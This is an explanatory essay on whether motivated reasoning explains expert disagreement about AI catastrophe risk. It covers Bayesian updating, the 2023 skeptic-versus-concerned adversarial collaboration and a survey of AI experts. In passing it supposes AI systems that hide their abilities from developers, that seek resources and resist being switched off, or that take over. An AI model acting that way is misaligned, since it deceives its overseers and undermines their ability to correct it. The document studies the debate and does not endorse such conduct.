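# Detecting motivated reasoning in expert disagreements about AI catastrophe

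## Motivated reasoning, principled resistance and how beliefs should change

Motivated reasoning means processing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. People tend to suspect it when a long argument changes nobody's mind, and in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) each side suspects the other. The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The "concerned" give a high probability and the "skeptics" a low one, though both have read many of the same arguments. When some members of the two groups spent eight weeks debating each other in 2023, their estimates hardly changed.

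Estimates of the probability vary widely. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01% in 2024. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun also considers Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". Amodei's own estimate in 2025 was 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, puts it above 95%. Ordinary researchers in the field fall in between. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 of them in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

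Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ partly because they are estimating different things. Some experts consider the next decade and others the next century, some count only extinction, and some assume that machines smarter than people will exist. But a skeptic and a concerned expert who agreed on what to estimate would usually still give very different figures, and each could suggest a motive for the other's view.

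### The motives on each side

Critics of the skeptics point to hope, income and professional pride as motives. Few people want to believe that their children are in danger. Anyone who builds AI or invests in it stands to lose from a slowdown, and researchers who have spent their careers in the field want their work to have done some good. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, describes this last motive in himself in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He recalls that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to go on with work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, until the release of ChatGPT made this too hard to keep believing.

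Critics of people who worry about AI catastrophe point to group loyalty, concern for reputation and the wish to be proved right. A researcher whose friends, colleagues and funders all take the risk seriously has personal and professional reasons not to doubt it. Someone who has predicted disaster in public for ten years will look foolish if none arrives, and may have come to like seeing themselves as one of the few willing to face bad news. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds self-importance and money to these motives. He interprets insiders' warnings that their products could end humanity as claims that their own work is supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment.

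Alexander lists several commercial versions of that charge: the companies are advertising how powerful their product is, distracting the public from plagiarism and water use, or seeking rules that would shut out smaller rivals. He thinks all of these are false, partly because experts with no company ties are just as worried and partly because the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to an accusation of salesmanship but a weaker one to an accusation of motivated reasoning, since a person who has repeated one warning for many years has more of their reputation at stake.

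People in both camps have motives that could bias them. Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, and he reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. His account of his old bias is useful as testimony, but he gives it after changing sides and in a letter meant to recruit. LeCun has a new AI company. Almost everyone who knows enough to have an opinion worth hearing has something at stake, so finding a motive does little to show whether an estimate is sound. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people perceive risk, warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too, and that we may see it only in people who disagree with us.

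### What motivated reasoning is

The modern account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. She argued that directional goals work through ordinary thinking. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that support it, then builds a case that ought to persuade a dispassionate observer. Because they don't notice that their search is one-sided, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity". For example, students who want to believe they will do well remember more of their successes than of their failures, but feel that they have reviewed their record impartially.

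On this account, people cannot believe whatever they like. They accept an unwelcome conclusion when they cannot find a respectable justification for the one they prefer. A vague question with little direct evidence therefore leaves more room for bias than a question whose answer can be looked up, and questions about the future of AI are among the vaguest.

Lying differs from motivated reasoning because a liar knows the statement is false. An executive who privately puts the risk at 1% but tells investors 20% is lying, and most of the commercial plots on Alexander's list are accusations of this kind. Ignorance is also different, because a person who has never heard an argument may change their mind when they hear it.

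Confirmation bias is harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning. It favours what a person already believes, whether or not the person likes it. Kunda describes an experiment by Snyder and Cantor in which people read a long account of someone's behaviour and, days later, judged whether that person would suit a certain job. Those who considered a job for an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour, and those who considered a job for an introvert recalled more introverted behaviour. They had no evident stake in either answer, but they looked for instances of whatever they had been told to check. Kunda suggests that wanting something to be true may only lead people to ask whether it is true, and that they then look for confirming instances as they would with any other question.

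In the AI debate, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning can affect a researcher's estimate of the risk in opposite ways. If a researcher expects catastrophe and dreads it, confirmation bias would help keep the estimate high, while motivated reasoning would lower it. If the same researcher also wants to be proved right, that wish conflicts with the hope of avoiding catastrophe, and an outsider can hardly tell the direction of the net bias.

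Psychologists have argued for half a century over whether wishes influence people's conclusions at all. In the 1970s critics pointed out that every supposed demonstration had another explanation, which was that people drew the flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs made it more plausible. Kunda's best reply comes from experiments in which people freely argue against their own opinion and then shift towards what they have said, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. The shift disappeared when the experimenters gave them a tranquilizer, which is hard to explain if the cause was purely intellectual.

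Wishes can bias reasoning, but claiming that they did so in a particular dispute is a much bigger step, and the old objection still applies to it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) counts that objection among the field's unsolved problems. What people want to be true is mostly also what they believe to be true, so welcome news fits both the wish and the belief. Explanations based on the wish and on the belief are then observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same data.

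### Principled resistance

Principled resistance is the innocent alternative to motivated reasoning. It means keeping one's view for reasons that bear on the truth, and it takes several forms.

Experts may disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities they give a claim before seeing the evidence at hand. A skeptic may start from the long record of failed prophecies of doom, while a concerned expert may start from the thought that a species that creates something more intelligent than itself will probably not stay in charge. They can end up far apart even if both treat new arguments fairly.

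Another principled reason to resist an argument is distrust of its source or of a whole kind of evidence. People often distrust long theoretical arguments. If a case for catastrophe needs ten steps, and each has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all ten hold is only 35%. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step argument that everything will be fine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more intuitive form of this distrust. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls laughing when he heard about the danger in 2013. He later came to find the argument strong but could not feel that it was about the real world, and for years he took that as a sign that he should be more skeptical. He still thinks gut feeling can protect people against clever arguments. He now gives it less weight here because it is hard to imagine, at a gut level, anything very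 unlike the present. Young men who sign up for a war, for example, may know that trenches are horrible without really expecting to experience that horror themselves.

A third reason people may not change their estimates after hearing an argument is that they have already taken it into account. Someone who weighed it three years ago has no reason to update when they hear it again. This matters a great deal among experts, because if they all knew the arguments beforehand, their estimates should stay the same.

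Hutmacher and colleagues describe a defence of scrutinising unwelcome arguments more harshly. A person who has good grounds for a view can reasonably expect arguments against it to contain mistakes, and so look harder for them. The defence holds only to the extent that the grounds are good. If someone chose which sources to trust because it suited them, the extra scrutiny protects the original error. A rival standard of rationality requires people to judge the quality of evidence without regard to which side it helps, which rules out the extra scrutiny altogether. Experiments can show which standard people follow but not which one they should follow.

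### Bayes' rule in odds

Judging whether someone revised a belief too little requires a standard for how much they should have revised it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, and a person who revises beliefs by this rule is called a Bayesian.

Take a person with a prior of 10%. Imagine some warning sign, perhaps an AI system that hides its abilities from its developers, which has a probability of 0.8 of turning up if catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. In its simplest form the rule is:

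posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a posterior (the probability after the evidence) of 4/13, or 30.8%. The sign's absence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and would instead lower the odds to 1 to 36 and the probability to 2.7%.

In these terms, a person who distrusts an argument thinks it would sound about as convincing if its conclusion were false, so they give it a ratio close to 1. An argument they have already taken into account has a ratio of exactly 1.

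When a probability is small, the change in percentage points understates how much a person has updated. Someone who starts at 0.1% and sees the same sign should go to 0.4%. That looks stubborn next to a jump from 10% to 30.8%, but both people have multiplied their odds by 4. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), turn that multiplication into addition. In base 2, the first person goes from about −10 to −8 and the second from −3.2 to −1.2, so both move two units. The same evidence moves every Bayesian by the same amount on this scale, provided they agree on its likelihood ratio. Percentage points also understate updates near 100%. A concerned expert at 99% who sees no sign should come down only to 96.1%, and stopping there does not make them a fanatic.

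### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to drift

A Bayesian's expected posterior equals their prior. In the example, the overall probability of seeing the sign is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The estimate therefore has a 26% chance of rising to 30.8% and a 74% chance of falling to 2.7%, and the weighted average of the two is 10%, the same as the prior. This holds in general because if people could foresee that tomorrow's evidence would on average raise their estimate, they would already have a reason to raise it today.

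Carlsmith infers from this that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, because their expected future probability would then be higher than their current one. Likewise, someone at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. He had seen many people, including himself, grow more worried with each impressive new model, even though they could have predicted that models would improve.

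The rule still allows beliefs to move in a predictable direction. Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks the next big model has an 80% chance of being "scary smart" and puts the overall chance of doom at 42%. That total could come from 50% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it is not. This person's estimate will probably rise by 8 points, but has a one-in-five chance of falling by 32. A reader of the essay gave an example in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks doom has a 1% chance of arriving each year until 2050, and no chance after that, will grow less worried each year it doesn't arrive. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, an essay on the same rule, also questions the habit of treating a slow, steady rise in someone's worry as a mistake. A series of small changes in one direction proves little unless we know how large a change the person was risking in the other.

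### A worked case of asymmetric updating

Asymmetric updating means moving further for welcome evidence than for unwelcome evidence of equal strength, and it does break the rule. Suppose a skeptic with the same 10% prior dislikes the warning sign and finds reasons to count it at a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4. The odds then rise only to 2 to 9, a probability of 18.2%. If no sign appears, the skeptic counts its absence at the full 1/4 and falls from 10% to 2.7%. A concerned expert can make the opposite mistake by counting the sign at 4 but its absence at 1/2 instead of 1/4.

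| How the person counts the evidence | After the sign | After no sign | Expected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 30.8% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| Discounts the warning | 18.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Discounts the reassurance | 30.8% | 5.3% | 11.9% |

Before any evidence arrives, the skeptic's expected belief falls from 10% to 6.7%, and the concerned expert's rises to 11.9%. The errors also accumulate. After three independent warning signs, a correct reasoner would be at 87.7%, while the skeptic, who halves the likelihood ratio each time, would be at 47.1%.

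All of this depends on knowing that the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose another skeptic sincerely thinks that such signs are common either way, with a probability of 6/7 if catastrophe is coming and 3/7 if it is not. Those figures give a ratio of 2 for the sign and 1/4 for its absence. This skeptic moves from 10% to either 18.2% or 2.7%, just as the biased skeptic does, yet by their own figures the expected posterior is exactly 10%. Similarly, an honest expert who thinks that disaster often comes without warning, and puts the two probabilities at 4/7 and 1/7, would update just as the biased concerned expert does.

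An observer could settle the matter for rain or disease by counting how often the sign had come before the event. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. The drift is also an average over many repetitions, while each expert lives through only one history. Asking the experts for their likelihoods does not solve the problem, because a motive could have shaped those too. Priors raise the same difficulty, as the political scientist Andrew Little showed by proving that they can look the same as motives.

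## Eight weeks of debate between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts

The eight-week debate of 2023 was the second attempt to see whether AI skeptics and people worried about AI could persuade each other. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. It brought specialists in AI and other dangers together with superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

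On AI the two groups hardly converged. According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They were often closer about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both groups were too cautious.)

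Neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation close to motivated reasoning. They argue that the result is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and had little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future, than if they were Bayesians patiently weighing clues. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, where they could soon be proved wrong. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

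This evidence suggests motivated reasoning, but it also has innocent explanations. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins when machines outthink people will make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. People who work with colleagues who share their worry will overestimate how common it is, whether or not they want others to agree with them. Both findings also concern only the believers in AI risk, so they aren't evidence that the superforecasters searched more fairly. And people can search for confirming evidence without wanting a particular conclusion, as the experiment with the extravert's job showed.

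Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two groups had never properly heard each other's arguments. Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months split among a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could consider recent AI progress to be hype, and had been unprepared to argue with them. If unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments was keeping the groups apart, more time and better-prepared opponents should have brought their estimates together.

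### The adversarial collaboration

FRI tested this idea in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. A journal version of the results, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025, but the 2024 report has the individual forecasts and quotes from the participants.

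Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each camp. The skeptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because FRI chose people for their views and their willingness to cooperate, the two groups may not be typical of their camps.

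The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. Under this very demanding definition, a disaster that killed 95% of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and related material suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff. Most of the debate took place on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's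 estimate of the risk. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with outside experts, including one from the AI company DeepMind.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI assigned the skeptics extra reading and paid everyone by the hour, up to a limit, so the difference does not measure interest alone. But the skeptics' hours make it hard to argue that they kept their view by refusing to look at the other side's case.

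### How far the estimates moved

At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians had moved towards each other, to 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's mean also fell, from 28.4% to 23.8% (the final forecasts listed in the report's appendix average 23.4%). But the skeptics' mean fell slightly too, from 0.54% to 0.46%, which was away from the concerned group's view.

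With only 11 people in each group, a single person can change the median, and this happened in both groups. The concerned group's median would have stayed at 25% if the participant who began in the middle had not moved from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose only because one skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them and none raised them. The largest drop was from 60% to 30%. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. Fifteen of the 22 participants therefore changed their minds at least a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on research questions, about 34% reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% said that nobody had,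 and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The higher share among the forecasters may partly reflect how change was measured, since a numerical forecast registers changes so small that a scholar asked about the same experience might not think to mention them.

### Which camp moved more

The skeptics' smaller movement in percentage points is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. The concerned median moved 5 points towards the skeptics, and the skeptical median moved 0.02 points in return, 250 times less. The gap is much smaller in log-odds. With natural logarithms, so that doubling the odds adds 0.69, the concerned median moved by −0.29 and the skeptical median by +0.18. To match the concerned camp's shift in log-odds, the median skeptic would have had to finish at 0.133% instead of 0.12%, a difference of about a hundredth of a percentage point.

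The comparison changes again with other statistics. This table uses the forecasts published by Rosenberg and colleagues, and a minus sign means a lower estimate of the risk. The last four rows leave out the skeptic with the typing error.

| Statistic | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the median, percentage points | −5 | +0.02 |
| Change in the median, log-odds | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Change in the mean, percentage points | −4.6 | −0.08 |
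| Average of individual changes, log-odds | −0.27 | +0.37 |
| The same average without one extreme skeptic | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| People who moved towards the other camp | 6 | 5 |
| People who moved away from it | 0 | 4 |

If we average each person's change in log-odds, the skeptics appear more open-minded than the concerned experts. This is almost entirely due to one skeptic, who went from one in a hundred million to one in a million. Without this person, the skeptics' average is negative. A hundredfold increase adds 4.6 to the log-odds, far more than any other change in the study, but it would not show up in a table of percentages. The same skeptic admitted that they had argued endlessly with themselves about the number of zeroes and had made the last revision "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Log-odds are the right scale for evidence, but they magnify guesswork when people choose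 between numbers too small for them to have a feel for.

A sign test avoids the problem of scale by counting only the direction of each change. If each concerned participant who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have gone the same way only 3% of the time. Five skeptics rose and four fell, which is as even a split as possible for nine people. The test does not compare the camps with each other, so it cannot show that the concerned camp responded to the debate and the skeptics did not. Of the 15 people who moved, 11 went towards the other side. If chance alone had decided which 11 people did so, they would have included all six concerned movers about 9% of the time. The sign test also treats the six as independent, though they had all been reading the same news.

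Asymmetric updating in the strict sense requires welcome and unwelcome evidence of equal strength. Nobody measured the strength of the arguments each camp heard, so even a clear difference in how far the camps moved would not have established it. If the skeptics had the better arguments, the concerned participants were right to move further.

It is also unclear which changes participants welcomed, since a concerned participant's wish to be proved right and hope of survival favor opposite changes. The six downward moves could therefore reflect open-mindedness or wishful thinking, and the skeptics' upward moves have the same ambiguity in reverse.

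### The reasons they gave

FRI asked participants why they had changed their estimates. Of the six concerned participants who had done so, Rosenberg and colleagues classify three as responding to policy and public attention instead of to the debate. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, governments had begun to talk about regulation, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the danger. The participant whose estimate fell from 60% to 30% thought that these events made a slowdown more likely. The concerned camp's median fell because another participant went from 25% to 20%, and that person attributed the change to the seriousness of the response, which had exceeded their "(fairly high) expectations", rather than to the skeptics.

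The third case is less clear. This participant went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which their original model had left out. Skeptics had insisted throughout that human responses would matter as much as technical progress, so the debate may have prompted this. The other three concerned participants who changed their forecasts did not mention policy. One put more weight on futures in which AI takes over but people survive, partly because of discussions on the forum. Another had learned that early humans drove fewer of their relatives to extinction than the participant had thought. The last gave no reason.

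Many skeptics already expected society to react to a growing threat, so the reaction was not news to them. Reassuring news might otherwise have lowered their estimates too, since evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3/4, enough to bring 25% down to 20%, should bring 0.10% down to 0.075%. One skeptic did cite regulation as a reason for lowering their estimate, arguing that it would hold back open-source development and cause the technology to stagnate.

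Several skeptics who raised their estimates gave the kind of reasons a debate should produce. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a dangerous period in which AI systems had growing control over people but not yet complete superiority. Another raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. That person later lowered it again and finished below where they began. A third realised they had misread the question and left out disasters that led to extinction only after 2100.

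The skeptic at one in a hundred million first raised their forecast after wondering, during a call, how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change it. They guessed about 50%, and thought that any change would almost certainly be upwards. It then occurred to them that their forecast might already be too low. The skeptic had worked out in conversation, and applied against their own position, the rule that a Bayesian's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later.

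Some of the downward moves look more convenient. One skeptic worked through a series of questions by Carlsmith that break the risk into steps, and got a result about a hundredth of their existing forecast. They then halved the forecast, explaining that they had been "hedging up" before. The skeptical camp generally distrusted arguments with many steps, yet this one helped to lower a skeptic's estimate. This is consistent with selective scrutiny but is only weak evidence of it, because this skeptic may never have objected to such calculations and moved the forecast only a small part of the way to the result.

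None of these explanations, however sincere, can rule out motivated reasoning, because people usually do not notice it in themselves. Crediting the news for a change of mind is also more comfortable than conceding that an opponent was right.

### Summaries of the other side's case

After the debate, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments from each side. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each camp's list of its own best arguments with the list its opponents had made for it, and the lists mostly matched.

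The skeptics' favourite arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that it is very hard to kill everyone, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants reported all three. A skeptic whom the report calls Flint wrote that "it will take a series of outcomes to achieve extinction", and Yael, from the concerned camp, made the same point by writing "Extinction looks conjunctive". Stella, also concerned, put the objection to theory in terms that many skeptics would gladly use. Stella described the case for catastrophe as a long line of reasoning about vague concepts such as intelligence, without direct empirical evidence, and added that such arguments are often wrong.

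The skeptics did about as well in return. They listed rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem), instrumental convergence and commercial pressure to be careless, all of which the concerned participants had also named. One skeptic, Blake, wrote in the other side's voice that the skeptics, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", had offered no convincing reply about instrumental convergence.

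The mismatches between the lists are also informative. Several skeptics had argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, but this is missing from the main points the researchers drew from the concerned camp's summaries. The skeptics, in turn, left out the claim that survival itself requires many things to go right. Instead, they included a point the concerned camp made much less often, that even an unlikely disaster justifies caution if it would be bad enough. People who put the risk at 0.1% would naturally find this their opponents' most sensible argument.

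Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, because the researchers sorted the answers into themes and judged the match themselves. They did not test whether skeptics, judging blind, could tell their own side's statements from imitations. Some participants complained that the other camp had misunderstood them, and FRI did not ask everyone whether they felt understood. Still, the summaries make it hard to believe that either side had missed the other's main points.

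However, someone can describe an opponent's case perfectly without weighing it fairly, and use that knowledge only to find faults in it. The summaries are evidence against ignorance as an explanation for the disagreement, but they aren't evidence for or against motivated reasoning.

### Disagreements beneath the disagreement

The skeptics believed that AI would become powerful. FRI surveyed both camps about a wider range of outcomes and found some surprising agreements.

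| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought | 88% | 90% |
| By 2100, powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| By 2100, AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 32% | 1% |
| By 2100, powerful AI is in use and typical well-being is above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
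| Within 1,000 years, extinction, a halved population or widespread misery because of AI | 40% | 30% |

The concerned participants expected AI to change the world enormously, for better or worse, while the skeptics expected more moderate results. The concerned group gave nearly three times as much probability as the skeptics to a future in which people are much happier than they are today. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

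The camps' long-run estimates were close because they disagreed more about when a disaster might happen than about whether it would. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Most of the concerned camp's probability of a very bad outcome fell before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the following centuries. These estimates make it less likely that the skeptics were unable to face the thought of an AI disaster, since someone who was would hardly give it a 30% chance. But their reasoning could still be motivated by a wish to believe that they and their children are safe, because a disaster in 2600 is compatible with that belief.

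Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the groups' different expectations about timing to general beliefs about how the world works. Skeptics assumed that complicated changes take a long time and that events seldom follow a theory for many steps. Concerned participants thought that earlier technologies were a poor guide to something more intelligent than its inventors, and preferred the example of large mammals, many of which died out after people arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that humans could live safely beside something much smarter.

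Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as a choice of default. The skeptics listed the things that must all happen for humanity to die out, multiplied their probabilities and got a low probability of extinction. The concerned experts did the same for survival and got a low probability of survival. Neither method is more rigorous. With five steps at 50% each, the skeptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned experts' method gives 97%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which outcome one treats as the default.

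A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows why this sort of resistance is hard to classify. Blake granted that present safeguards seemed insufficient and doubted that people would invent better ones in time, then remarked that this "may seem inconsistent with my forecast". Wesley agreed with both points but could not see how they led to a risk of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for possibilities that nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for people.

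Blake may have accepted the argument's premises and rejected its conclusion because the conclusion was unpleasant, but we should expect the same behaviour from someone who has seen many plausible stories about the future fail and distrusts this one for that reason. Wesley also had a default, which was that if you rearranged the atoms of the universe at random, most of the results would contain no people. That is true, but it is not obviously a better starting point for a forecast about the next 77 years than the fact that people are still here.

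### Why the skeptics hardly moved

Several explanations fit the small changes in the skeptics' views. The least charitable is that they did not want to believe in the danger and so found fault with each argument for it. The study's findings are consistent with this explanation but do not favor it over the others.

The skeptics' low starting point would have limited their movement in any case. A skeptic at 0.1% would have had to multiply their odds by about 54 to rise by 5 percentage points, the amount by which the concerned group's median fell. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that the skeptics could not consistently have expected to move much. This explains why a low estimate tends to stay low but doesn't justify it, because the same would apply to someone who reached 0.1% through wishful thinking.

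The skeptics may also have known the arguments already. They had spent four months in the tournament, and FRI chose them partly because they had explained their forecasts well there. The concerned participants worked on the subject, so they had presumably met the standard objections too. But some people in both camps reported learning something, so prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

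The skeptics said the arguments left them unmoved because they distrust theory. Gus, for example, said that thought experiments of this kind deserved "a high degree of skepticism", a view he had reached after years of discussing them at college. If this is a settled principle, it should apply equally to long theoretical arguments that AI will be safe, and to subjects in which the skeptics have nothing at stake. FRI did not test either. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the same people disagree about theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments tend to forecast accurately. A skeptic who accepted a ten-step argument about economics but rejected one about AI would need to justify the difference, as would a concerned expert who did the reverse.

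Rosenberg and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. They write that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that people find hard to put into words, or from "potentially non-epistemic factors", and refer readers to Kunda and others on motivated thinking. They also mention professional training, personality and social incentives. They noticed that skeptics answered emails more readily and met deadlines more often, and some early readers guessed that the concerned camp might be more open to new experiences. These are impressions of 22 people, and a personality trait does not by itself show a motive, since a conscientious person may prefer well-tested methods without preferring any particular answer.

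### Whose change of mind would count

Some of the best evidence that social ties affect these beliefs came from the search for cruxes. FRI asked participants how various events before 2030 would change their estimates, and found that the most informative question for each camp was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers said their own estimates had halved. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said it would not change their estimates. The skeptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, if the typical superforecaster came to estimate the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

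The two camps did not treat each other as equally likely to be right. If the median skeptic and the median concerned participant had done so and met halfway in log-odds, both would have finished at about 1.8%. The concerned participants were slightly more willing to learn from the other side, since they would have updated more if superforecasters had changed their minds than the skeptics would have if alignment researchers had.

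Loyalty to a group could produce this pattern, since people who want to stay in good standing with their colleagues will find it easier to change their minds once their colleagues have. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers as a source of information. If people whose judgement you trust become alarmed, they have probably seen something alarming, but you learn less when people whose reasoning you already consider poor change their minds. Gus made this point about the alignment researchers, saying that it would depend on why they had changed their views.

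The second explanation is principled only if participants had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. A skeptic who trusts superforecasters for their record has such a reason, although that record comes mostly from questions about politics a year or two ahead. A concerned expert can say that alignment researchers know the subject best, although people who think the risk is small seldom choose that career. Conformity and trust would also produce the same answers to FRI's questions. Telling them apart would require observing how participants respond to alarming or reassuring evidence before their peers have reacted. Someone who relied on peers for information should respond straight away, while someone who was following the group would wait.

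## Two before-and-after surveys on the case for AI risk

The participants in the 2023 debate spent weeks on the arguments. Two later studies measured what larger groups believed immediately before and after a much shorter exposure to the case for concern. AI experts read a brief text in one study, and members of the public attended a lecture in the other. Participants in both studies also reported how much they already knew about the subject, which helps to test the suspicion, familiar from the 2022 tournament, that many skeptics have never properly encountered the arguments.

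### A reading experiment with AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. About two-thirds were academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. They also rated how "plausible and convincing" they found the text.

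Three of the texts were warnings. An excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is mostly about the dangers of other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid scenario for the near future. The fourth text, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

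Field took the nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews. The table gives the answers before the reading, with averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
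| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
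| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

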